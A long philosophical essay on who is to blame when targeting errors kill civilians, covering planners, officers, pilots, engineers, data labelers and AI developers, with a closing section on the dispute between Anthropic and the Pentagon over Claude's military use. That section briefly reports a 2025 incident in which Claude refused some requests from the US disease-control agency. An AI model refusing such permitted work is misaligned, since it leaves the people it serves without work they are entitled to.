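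The argument assumes that neither person intends the harm and that the earlier one rejects what the later one is trying to do. It fits the analyst whose "investigate only" list an officer used for bombing, but not a commander who wants 1,000 strikes a day and gets them. The commander may not want any bakers to die, but shared the officer's purpose of carrying out the strikes.

Bazargan-Forward gives another example, about people who don't want the harm but do almost nothing to avoid it. A lazy man gets rid of his guns by throwing them out of his car in a high-crime part of town, and someone uses one to commit murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks the murderer has wronged the lazy man as well as the victim, but that the lazy man would be hypocritical to complain. A planner who lowers a threshold without asking about the errors has about as much right to complain when an officer bombs the wrong man.

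If the file is false, the person who acted later can have a complaint against the one who acted earlier. The vandal can't tell the employee that he made her steal the bulldozer, because she knew what she was doing. But if an analyst knowingly left a doubt out of the file, the officer can fairly say, "You made me kill a baker." The officer meant to approve an attack on a fighter, and the analyst controlled whether the officer would find out otherwise. By Bazargan-Forward's own reasoning, the analyst then seems to have wronged both the baker and the officer.

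Bazargan-Forward accepts that the earlier person can still be more accountable overall because of differences in intention, risk and excuses, and does not settle whether a later choice makes that person's conduct less bad. So even where the argument succeeds in giving us a reason to blame the officer more, it doesn't hold that we should blame the planner less.

### Full blame for someone else's act

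Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely does. He compares two cases, with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*, in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, with an 80 percent chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and he knows Omar well enough to put the chance of revenge at 80 percent. Omar could resist the urge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does.

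Blomberg argues that Stringer directly controls only the movements of his own body, whether he moves a finger to fire a gun or his tongue and lips to speak to Omar. He doesn't control what happens next, since a bird might fly into the path of the bullet and Omar might change his mind. We still blame a gunman for the death, and not just for moving his finger, because he intended and foresaw that the movement would cause it, and it did so in roughly the way he expected. The same is true when Stringer speaks to Omar. So if Stringer is fully to blame for the shooting, he is also fully to blame for Omar's killing of Mouzone, and Omar can be fully to blame too. By "fully" Blomberg means that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw.

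Critics object that Stringer has much less control over Omar than over a gun, since Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and give up. Blomberg, citing the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, replies that Stringer's blame depends on whether he can foresee the result. Blomberg adds that chains of command usually make other people's free choices easier to predict. His argument won't persuade anyone who thinks we are to blame only for what we directly control, because he assumes that luck can affect what a person is to blame for.

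Blomberg's main argument covers people who intend wrongdoing. If a planner knows that a man is a civilian and adds his name to the queue because he wants him dead, the planner is as much to blame as if he had dropped the bomb himself, even if an honest officer approved the strike. Most planners don't intend this. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can share responsibility for it, but is less than fully to blame. That would reduce the blame on a planner who carelessly forwarded the baker's name, but it would also reduce the blame on a careless officer, since neither meant to kill a civilian. On this view, blame depends on what people intend and foresee, and acting earlier doesn't reduce it.

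Two people in the same chain can still deserve different amounts of blame. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality. Similarly, if planners choose a small bomb and the officer switches to a large one, the officer alone may be to blame for the deaths next door.

### Why blame is not a fixed sum

According to Blomberg, Stringer can be to blame even if Omar is fully to blame. Like Zimmerman and several other philosophers, Blomberg rejects the "pie model" of blame, in which one person's full blame leaves none for anyone else.

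Requiring more people to approve a target doesn't make the analyst who acted earlier less to blame, because it changes nothing about what the analyst knew and did. If blame were a fixed amount split equally, an analyst and one officer would each bear half. Requiring eight more officers to sign the same form would cut each person's share to a tenth, even if none of the eight read the file. With enough signatures, each person's share of the blame for a massacre would be close to zero.

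Blame may seem to divide like a pie because compensation somewhat does. If the baker's family is owed $100,000 and the analyst pays all of it, the officer owes them nothing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that courts commonly hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss.

Courts also hold two people responsible for one death. Du Bois-Pedain mentions a case in which a suspect used another person as a shield, and a police officer fired at the suspect and killed that person. The law still treated the suspect as a cause of the death, although the officer's shot was careless enough to justify a claim for damages.

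A later check can reduce the blame on someone who acted earlier, if that person had good reason to rely on it. Suppose an analyst forwards 100 doubtful files for review and expects 20 of them to be wrong. If past results show that the reviewing officer catches 16 of every 20 mistakes, the analyst can expect four wrongful strikes. If the analyst knows that the officer catches only one in 20, the analyst can expect 19, and forwarding the same files is much worse. The analyst's blame here depends on what they reasonably believe when they send the files, so the officer's later signature doesn't change it. An analyst who learns that officers spend 20 seconds on each name can no longer rely on the check.

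Officers can likewise rely on analysts, within the same limits. A busy officer has good reason to trust a team whose files have passed spot checks, but not one whose work nobody has tested. If the analyst counts on the officer to catch mistakes while the officer counts on the analyst not to make any, and neither has good reason to, both are to blame.

### Who gets the blame in practice

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common way that blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. An officer who has to approve every strike could easily end up in that position.

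The political theorist Dennis Thompson described almost the opposite outcome in 1980, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to say who is responsible, and perhaps nobody answers for it. Thompson argued that this doesn't excuse the officials, who remain personally responsible for what they contribute.

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants read about an oil spill involving a faulty rig. They held the company that had made the decisions about the rig more responsible than the company that had installed it. Officials who insist that the approving officer makes the final decision present the planners as only supplying information. If the public accepts that description, the experiment suggests that it will probably blame the officer more. But the public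 may instead see the officer as carrying out a president's campaign, and then the same tendency to blame the decision-maker would direct more of the blame to the president.

The known targeting errors have so far been closer to Thompson's pattern. The committee that reviewed the 1999 embassy bombing recommended investigating nobody, and the public still doesn't know who approved the school in Minab as a target. That could change if the Pentagon publishes its findings. If it names the officer who approved the target but not the people who left the record uncorrected or set the pace, that officer will probably take most of the blame.

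## Do theories of killing that start from the person who fires still work?

An officer approved the strike on the school in Minab, and somebody else launched the missiles. Philosophers who write about killing in war usually start with the person who fires. Their examples tend to involve a soldier who can see an attacker and choose whether to shoot, but many people who release bombs can't see whom they are about to kill.

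### What the pilot knows

In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post, Ekelhof describes a routine bombing mission. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot will use JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, an estimate of collateral damage, the recommended weapons and the weather forecast.

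The pilot's main job is to fly to where the bomb can reach the target. The pilot probably won't see the compound or anyone near it. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. Because the expected collateral damage is low, the pilot may not have to ask for clearance. The pilot gathers no intelligence and makes no legal assessment, but trusts that the staff who approved the target did both.

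This pilot is better briefed than one on a dynamic mission, who may take off knowing only the coordinates of an area to patrol. When a target turns up, commanders pass on just enough information to hit it, and the pilot may never learn what it was.

A drone crew can watch a house on video for hours and may notice children whom the F-16 pilot would miss. But a fighter can look just like his neighbour from above, so the crew still depends on the file to identify the fighter.

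Pilots and drone crews can refuse to fire, but they need a reason. US law requires soldiers to disobey a "manifestly unlawful" order, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan notes in *The Prevention of Unjust Wars*. That rule helps a soldier ordered to shoot prisoners, but it is little help to a pilot with a set of coordinates, because he can't tell from them whether the target is a school or a depot.

The campaign group Article 36 doesn't accept that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is real human control. Ekelhof notes that one could argue the opposite, since a properly briefed pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. But Ekelhof thinks the better question is whether the military as a whole controls its targeting decisions, because control is spread across many people.

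Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece on the Iran war, argues that the laws of war have assumed an accountable person "at the end of the kill chain" since 1863, and that AI has removed that person. But Ekelhof's pilot couldn't have explained the choice of target either, even though no AI chose it. The pilot could have pointed to people who had studied the compound, whereas if an opaque classifier picked the target, there may be nobody who can explain the choice.

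### Walzer and McMahan

The deaths in the compound raise three separate questions: who killed the people there, who decided that they would die, and who was liable to defensive harm. A person is liable to defensive harm if a victim, or someone protecting the victim, could harm that person in defence without wronging them.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the classic modern defence of the view that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. On this view, they have "an equal right to kill" each other even if their side's war is unjust, and they answer only for how they fight. Walzer argues that soldiers lose their right not to be attacked because they pose a danger to others. He also thinks that states leave them so little choice about fighting that "their war is not their crime".

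*The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2004) objects that this reasoning gives soldiers an excuse for killing, not a right to kill. Walzer says that a bank robber who shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun can't plead self-defence, and McMahan asks why a soldier in a war of aggression should be able to. He adds that an army at peace, with no plans for war, poses no danger to anyone. By Walzer's reasoning, a surprise attack on that army would be wrong, but the attackers might do no wrong if they gave a warning and attacked once their victims had begun to mobilise.

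McMahan applies the ordinary morality of self-defence to war. People become liable if they are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, and each person answers for their own part in it. A strike on a baker the army has mistaken for a fighter threatens him with wrongful harm even if the war is just.

Both theories can include planners. Walzer's rules cover how an army fights, which includes how it chooses targets. But he and the philosopher Avishai Margalit also wrote that we can demand that soldiers "react morally to concrete combat situations", and a pilot above the clouds has little to react to. McMahan is clearer about people who act well before the harm occurs. In *Individual Liability in War* (McMahan, 2012), a man tampers with a car's brakes, hoping to kill the driver. The next day, the driver can avoid going over a cliff only by steering into him. McMahan thinks the driver may do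 so, although the man is no longer attacking anyone.

The best-known cases are less helpful. In McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, a resident mistakes a harmless visitor for a murderer and attacks him. McMahan thinks the resident has made himself liable to be killed. In another case, borrowed from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff, and the falling man will crush you unless you impale him on your umbrella. Most people think you may impale him, although he has done nothing wrong.

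A pilot with a false file is a bit like the resident, who acts on a mistaken belief, and a bit like the falling man, who is on a course that somebody else set. Thomson gives the villain only one sentence, though he is the one who decided to put your life in danger. Most planners aren't villains, but they also make the decision that puts someone's life in danger.

Tadros, a legal philosopher, thinks it can be permissible to kill someone who isn't liable to be killed. So even if a blameless pilot isn't liable, it may still be permissible to shoot the plane down.

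Timing also helps explain why these theories focus on whoever fires. *Complicitous Liability in War* (Bazargan 2013) summarises McMahan's view that people are liable to be killed only if killing them would help stop the threat. While an analyst is writing the baker's file on Monday, stopping the analyst could save the baker. By Friday, when the jet is overhead, only stopping the jet can save him. The pilot is then the person to stop, but this doesn't show that the pilot decided the baker should die.

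Bazargan (now Bazargan-Forward) objects that many soldiers contribute very little to the wars they fight in, which makes it hard for McMahan to explain why they are all liable. The objection is weaker when applied to an analyst who helps produce hundreds of targets and may contribute more than many pilots.

### One person decides and another acts

Bazargan-Forward, who argued in 2016 that acting last can make a person's conduct worse, later developed a theory that gives more weight to those who act first. Normally the same person decides what to do and then does it, but one person, the "deliberator", can decide while another, the "executor", carries out the decision. *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor* (Bazargan-Forward, 2022) covers how people divide these roles through promises, requests, agreements and shared action.

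In *Ulterior Motives and Moral Injury in War*, Bazargan-Forward (2023) applies the theory to soldiers. In the paper's example, a captain orders a pilot to bomb a munitions factory. The raid will also kill dozens of villagers, but it will help end an unjust war, and we are to suppose that this justifies the raid. The pilot wants only to destroy the factory, but the captain secretly wants the villagers dead.

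Bazargan-Forward argues that the purpose of the pilot's act was to kill the villagers, even though the pilot neither intended their deaths nor knew that the captain wanted them. An order gives the pilot a reason to obey and a reason to set aside most objections, so the captain's reasons replace the pilot's own deliberation. Villagers who asked why the pilot had bombed them would need to hear the captain's reasons. Anscombe similarly focused on Truman rather than the crew that bombed Hiroshima.

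The pilot is still accountable, because the pilot controls whether to obey. Bazargan-Forward contrasts the pilot's case with one in which a terrorist rigs your phone to set off a bomb when you answer it. Killing people isn't your purpose in answering, because the terrorist has no authority over you.

Payton (2024), in *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret*, argues that the natural reading of Bazargan-Forward's theory, on which the executor literally acts on the deliberator's reasons, is problematic and doesn't seem to be what Bazargan-Forward means. Payton also argues that what Bazargan-Forward does mean doesn't seem to support the theory's moral judgments about the executor. In the bombing case, for example, if the pilot would have flown the same raid for an honest captain, it is hard to see how this captain's secret wish makes the pilot's conduct any worse.

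In *Reasons and Luck*, Bernstein objects that Bazargan-Forward's theory implies that people can be accountable for deaths they did not cause. In one of Bazargan-Forward's cases, an assassin has already agreed to kill a politician when a second client, the Mastermind, offers a much smaller fee for the same killing. The assassin accepts, forgets about the offer and kills the politician as planned. Bazargan-Forward holds the Mastermind accountable for the murder, which Bernstein thinks stretches accountability too far.

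To repair the theory, Blomberg (2024) proposes in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* that a deliberator's reasons determine the purpose of an act only if they help cause it in the right way. The theory would still apply to most targeting, since crews normally strike because an officer ordered them to. But it may lose its ability to explain accountability in some other cases. Suppose hundreds of criminals each give a small sum to hire a killer, and no single donation makes a difference. Bazargan-Forward can explain why each donor is accountable, while Blomberg admits to being less sure about such cases. An officer who approves a strike that a colleague would have approved anyway is in a similar position to the donors.

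The theory is also limited when a strike results from a mistake. If the army bombs a baker because his file calls him a fighter, the purpose of the strike was to kill a fighter, and that purpose may not be wrong. His family can use the theory to identify the officer who gave the order as the person to approach, but not to determine whether anyone was careless with the file.

### When software does part of the deciding

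Suppose software gives the baker a score of 83 because he uses a militant's old phone. Commanders have told officers to attack anyone who scores above 80, and the approving officer checks only that the target is a man. The baker's widow asks the pilot why her husband died. The pilot refers her to the officer, who refers her to the score. The only reason anyone in the chain had to kill this particular man was that his score was above 80.

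The software isn't a deliberator in Bazargan-Forward's usual sense. It makes no agreements with the officer and has no aims, so an officer who is free to ignore it doesn't take on its purposes. But if commanders order officers to treat its output as binding, as Abraham's sources alleged, the software gains a kind of authority from the commanders. They also set the general aim of killing fighters, and the software selects each target.

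Bernstein argues that it is hard to say exactly who or what can count as a deliberator. If an employer can supply the reasons for what an employee does, perhaps TikTok's algorithm can do the same for a teenager who picks up prejudices from it. If the theory requires a human source, Bernstein adds, one can trace the algorithm back to its programmers and the company's founders.

In targeting, that search would find people who helped cause the death but had no authority over the pilot. A better candidate is the commander who set the rule about scores above 80. The commander did deliberate, but about a class of people rather than the baker.

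Bazargan-Forward also leaves open how to work out a group's purpose when its leaders have different reasons. This problem often arises in a kill chain, where the commander may want to weaken an armed group, the approving officer may want to keep up the pace, and the analyst may believe that the baker is a fighter.

### Can limits set in advance count as control?

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launching it, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. They can restrict its range, its explosive power, where and when it operates, and what it treats as a target.

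Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map can keep the weapon away from building sites or send it at night. If it still hits a bulldozer, Wood thinks the soldier was in control, just as someone who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without knowing where each fragment will go.

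Suppose, using invented numbers, that the square holds ten tanks at all hours and five bulldozers that work by day. At night, each bulldozer has a 2 percent chance of running. If the weapon hits every heavy vehicle whose engine is on, a daytime attack destroys five bulldozers and a night attack destroys 0.1 on average. By attacking at night, the soldier spares nearly all the drivers without seeing any of them.

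Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user has decided. He uses Sean Welsh's terms to separate the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. For Wood, control depends on having people in the policy loop. If he is right, people can make the decision well before the shot, and nobody has to be present when the weapon fires.

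Wood is more worried about decision-support software than about autonomous weapons, because it often leads people to hand over their judgment even though they still make every choice to strike. One objection is that an officer who sets the parameters of a targeting program is doing the same thing as someone who deploys an autonomous weapon. Wood replies that the person deploying the weapon must think through the whole attack beforehand, while someone using decision support sees the machine's suggestion first and thinks afterwards.

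That describes the officer who approves the strike well, but the person who set the threshold also did their thinking beforehand. The same software can therefore carry out one person's policy while weakening another's judgment. In the baker's case, the commander who chose 80 was in the policy loop, and the officer who checked only that the target was a man added very little.

The comparison is imperfect because Wood's soldier chooses one square and a few hours, while a classifier may cover a whole population for months. Wood also requires users to know a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and someone who lowers a threshold without checking the new error rate lacks that knowledge. They may still be responsible, though, because Wood says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun and is using it with gross negligence.

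### Which question does each theory answer?

| | Who killed? | Who decided? | Who is liable to defensive harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | The soldiers who fight | Leaders choose the war; soldiers answer for how they fight | Soldiers on both sides, because they pose a danger |
| McMahan | Not the main question | Not the main question | Anyone responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, including planners |
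| Bazargan-Forward | The executor | The deliberator | Possibly even people whose help made no difference |
| Wood | The person who used the weapon | The person who set its limits and launched it | Not addressed |

McMahan and Bazargan-Forward can both be right about the same strike. The baker's brother might be justified in shooting down the jet to save him, even though an officer at headquarters made the decision and the pilot had no reason to doubt it. The brother's right to stop the pilot does not imply that the pilot chose the baker, nor does the officer's decision imply that the pilot did not kill him.

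### The last person who can refuse

One good reason to keep paying attention to the person who fires is that the other people involved can still reverse their decisions before that point. An analyst can withdraw a file and a commander can cancel an approval, but once the pilot has released a GPS-guided bomb, it is usually too late.

The crew may also see something that nobody could have known earlier. Suppose civilians walk into the target area after approval in four of every 100 strikes, and a crew with a clear view notices them and calls off the attack in three of those four. That crew prevents three mistakes that a crew above the clouds would not.

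McMahan has a broader reason for wanting soldiers to think for themselves. Leaders can't fight a war alone, so they need many other people to agree to kill. Augustine thought that a soldier acting under authority was only "the sword in the hand" of the person who used it, and was not responsible for the deaths. McMahan thinks this attitude wastes an important protection against unjust wars, because soldiers who believe they do no wrong by fighting have little moral reason to refuse. A century ago, he writes, everyone would have expected a duty to disobey unlawful orders in combat to destroy the chain of command, but it hasn't done so.

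This protection weakens as armies need fewer people. Suppose each person working on a campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting to it. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. With 20 people, it is about 2 percent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, whereas real colleagues influence one another, and commanders can ignore a lone objector. Still, software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 leaves far fewer people who might object.

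A crew's freedom to refuse protects nobody if the crew can't tell when it should refuse. Along with the coordinates, armies could give crews a recent picture of the target and a short explanation of why it is on the list. A crew with a recent picture of the school in Minab might have seen its pink and blue walls and questioned why it was listed as a naval building.

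## Are engineers, data labelers and model developers responsible for the deaths?

The people who make targeting software usually finish their work long before a crew takes off, and few learn whom it helped to kill. Radeljić (2026) argues in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* that responsibility is split among designers, engineers, commanders and politicians until "none may fully 'own' the action". But these people make different decisions and know different amounts, so some may be much more responsible than others.

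| Group | What they can settle | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers of a targeting system | What the software learns to look for, which errors count most and what officers see | That the system helps choose targets, and often how often it is wrong |
| Data labelers | How to mark each image or recording, within somebody else's instructions | Often not even who the customer is |
| Developers of general models | What the model can do, what it refuses and how it reports doubt | That a military uses the model, but rarely for which tasks |
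| Executives | Which contracts to sign, on what terms, and when to end them | The customer and the broad purpose |

### What engineers build into the software

Engineers choose the positive examples, the cases that show the software what to look for. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender's positive examples included civil defence workers. If so, the software had learned to give people like them high scores, and raising the threshold would not reliably have protected them.

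Engineers also choose the categories. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the journalist Katrina Manson describes an early problem with Maven. The Pentagon wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart in drone video, but sometimes it had only three pixels to work with, so Microsoft decided to use only two categories, people and vehicles. That may have been better than guessing someone's age from three pixels, and Manson says the algorithms have since improved. But if eight of the ten people on the screen were children, the software would label all ten only as people, and someone would have to look at the video to learn that most were children.

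During training, engineers also tell the software how much each kind of mistake costs, and this can distort the scores. Suppose they count a missed fighter as four times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the real probability that a man is a fighter, a standard classifier will then tend to give him a score of

4p / (4p + 1 − p)

A man with a 50 percent chance of being a fighter scores 80 out of 100. An officer who attacks only people who score above 80 may think this rule is cautious, without realizing that the engineers have already made the trade-off the officer believes the rule makes. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards or warn the officer, but the officer depends on them to do so.

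The interface matters for the same reason. Engineers decide whether the date of a target's record appears beside the target or three clicks away, and whether an officer can dismiss a warning without dealing with it. A commander can order a different design, but only after noticing what the current one leaves out.

### The labelers of Project Maven

Software that recognises objects needs thousands of images in which people have marked those objects. In October 2017 Google, then working on Maven, sent overhead images to a company called CrowdFlower, later Figure Eight, which gave labelling work to people online. The Intercept (2019) reported that the labels helped Google's software tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. An account executive at Figure Eight said the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. The company offered similar tasks for driverless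 cars, so workers would have had trouble guessing the purpose from the images.

More recent labelers may know more about the purpose of their work, since some could learn it from a press release. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA announces $708M data labeling RFP* (2024) names Maven as one of the programmes the contract would support. According to Breaking Defense, the start-up Enabled Intelligence won the contract, which includes teaching software to identify "targets of interest".

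Each labeler also has very little effect on the result. Suppose 500 people label 100,000 images, three people label each image, and the majority decides between two possible labels. Each person labels 600 images and, with an error rate of 5 percent, gets 30 wrong. A mistake survives only if at least one of the other two people makes it too. If they err independently, the chance is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, so about three of the 30 mistakes survive. By contrast, an engineer who tells all the labelers to mark any long object as a weapon affects every image that contains one. At Google, engineers spent the first month improving the guidelines for the workers.

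Other labelers have had suspicions they could not confirm. *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (Miceli, 2025) describes Fatma, a Syrian refugee in Bulgaria who separated cars, people and buildings in satellite images. She thought the architecture looked familiar. Her manager told Miceli that the company refused work on weapons and that the client made automatic piloting systems for aircraft. The client's website also mentioned surveillance drones.

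The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that Appen, an Australian company, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. The contracts were for language data, not images of targets. Ismail, a Somali refugee in Kenya, transcribed recordings for Appen and used to ask his friends what the recordings were for. Two of the contracts mentioned Somali, and the United States was bombing Somalia at the time, but the reporters could not establish whether his work went to the military. Kauffman's *Done Data Work?* (2026) goes further than that evidence in saying that workers contributed to systems used to surveil Palestine and Venezuela.

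### Two accounts of complicity

Philosophers use "complicity" to mean responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally do their part in a shared plan are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. In his view, each crew was still accountable because it took part in burning the city.

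Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give more weight to what a person contributes. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they ask how essential the contribution was or could have been, how close it was to the wrong, and what the person knew or should have known. They put the factors together in a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for their own act, which depends on how freely they acted and what they knew. B is the badness of the wrong, C is the size of the contribution and S is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but if R is zero, the blame is zero, however bad the wrong was and however essential the contribution.

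A Figure Eight worker who thought the images were for driverless cars is therefore not complicit on either account. The worker meant to join a labeling project, not a military campaign, and could not reasonably have found out more. Fatma's suspicion raises R a little, but neither she nor Miceli could be sure what the images were for. If her images went to a weapons project, she has a complaint against whoever concealed it, much as Bazargan-Forward's careless employee has one against the vandal who takes the bulldozer.

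Lisa Ling worked on military computers for years before joining the Air Force's drone surveillance programme. In *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare*, Ling (2024) admits that she had not wanted to know whether such equipment helped to target or kill people. An engineer who doesn't want to know, and so avoids reading the test results on a targeting system, can't use the labeler's excuse of having no way to know, because the engineer could have read them.

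Suppose an engineer builds the part of a targeting system that ranks suspects. She knows how it will be used, and she has seen a test in which one name in ten was wrong. On Kutz's account, she has joined the army's plan to find and attack fighters. Nobody on her project wants to kill a baker, whereas the Dresden crews meant to burn the city. But she has still joined a plan to attack everyone on the list, mistakes included, if she knows that officers won't check it before attacking, though not if she has good reason to expect careful checks.

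Lepora and Goodin would probably judge her more harshly than the labeler on every factor except shared purpose, which may be zero for both. But if the strikes are justified, B is zero in their formula, so there is no wrongdoing for her to be complicit in.

Both accounts have trouble with an honest mistake. Suppose a careful officer bombs the baker because the software hid an uncertainty that no check could have revealed. The officer has done nothing blameworthy, so there may be no wrongdoer for the engineer to assist, but it would be odd if this cleared the engineer. If she carelessly hid the uncertainty, she is better described as directly responsible for her own fault than as an accomplice.

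Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, reaches a similar conclusion using the idea of joint responsibility. He argues that leaders who deploy a weapon knowing it is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust deaths that follow, and that designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. In his main example, though, people work much more closely together. An analyst decides that a man is laying a roadside bomb, and a drone operator fires because of what the analyst says. Each acts because the other will do their part, and both want the man killed only if he really is laying a bomb. An engineer who left the project a year earlier has no such link to that death, so her share of the responsibility must depend on what she knew about the system.

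### Do designers ever decide on a strike?

A designer might reply that she decides only about types of action. She may have decided that the software should flag people who use a militant's old phone, but she never decided that anyone should bomb the baker's house on Tuesday. Bombing the house takes a separate decision about a particular man, which somebody else makes.

If someone else really does decide on each strike, designers have a good argument that they aren't responsible for the deaths. The same image software can help an army find a missile launcher or avoid a crowded market, and its designer doesn't control how the army uses it. She also can't weigh a strike's military value against the lives of people nearby, because she knows nothing about either. If designers answered for every strike that used their software, the makers of maps and radios would have to answer for nearly everything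 an army does.

The argument gets weaker as the later decision involves less judgment. A person who designs a landmine also decides only about a type of person, whoever steps on it, but nobody later decides whether to kill the particular person who does. Software becomes more like a mine if officers must attack everyone above a certain score and check only that the target is a man.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, adapt the trolley problem, in which a bystander must choose whether to pull a lever and divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They imagine instead that you design the AI model that picks the track, and they think it obvious that having "only" designed it doesn't relieve you of all responsibility. That seems right, but nobody in their version reviews the model's choice, so the example fits an autonomous weapon better than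 a system whose output an officer examines for an hour.

The argument also assumes that design ends before the war. Manson says that engineers improved Maven's algorithms while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment. An engineer who adjusts a system every week after seeing last week's mistakes still decides only about types, but she knows who uses the system, how carefully they check its output and roughly what her next change will do. She is in much the same position as an officer who sets a threshold.

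### When companies withdraw

Google was the first large company whose staff publicly rebelled over Maven. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google defended the work by saying that its technology "flags images for human review" (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). The Intercept found that executives had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, although internal documents showed that it was expected to grow to $250 million. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in 2025.

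Maven continued without Google. Palantir built the interface that officers use now, and companies including Microsoft and Amazon supplied algorithms. The protest may therefore have saved nobody, though it could have delayed the project. For Kutz, leaving still had a point because the engineers who left were no longer taking part, but that reason may not satisfy an engineer who cares mainly about the victims.

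Some engineers stayed because they thought their work would save lives. Clarifai, a New York start-up whose software had once identified wedding cakes, lost the support of some of its staff when it joined Maven. Its leaders told Manson that the Marine colonel running the project had persuaded them that more accurate information would mean fewer mistakes. An engineer can reasonably act on that hope, but the outcome depends partly on whether commanders use the software to check targets better or to strike more of them.

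In August 2025 The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources said officers had used the recordings when preparing air strikes in Gaza. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other business with the ministry. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon.

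Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. Not looking protects customers' privacy, but it also meant that journalists found out what a customer was doing with Microsoft's product before the company acted. Executives can choose how much they will be able to know, for instance by writing a right to inspect into the contract. A military will often have good reasons to refuse, and the executives must then decide whether to sell without that right.

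### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Claude, a general language model made by Anthropic, shows how little control a developer may have. According to an April 2026 court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Claude was part of Maven and helped suggest and rank targets in Iran. This is plausible because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) confirms that defence contractors supply products that integrate Claude, but it does not show that any particular target came from the model.

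Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. The day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk.

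Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for AI. It said it was describing how its models behave, not second-guessing military operations, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that its lawyers later argued that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

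The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on what it may do, and that no vendor should be able to veto lawful operations. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a military that depends on a product faces operational uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The government's lawyers also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the US disease-control agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

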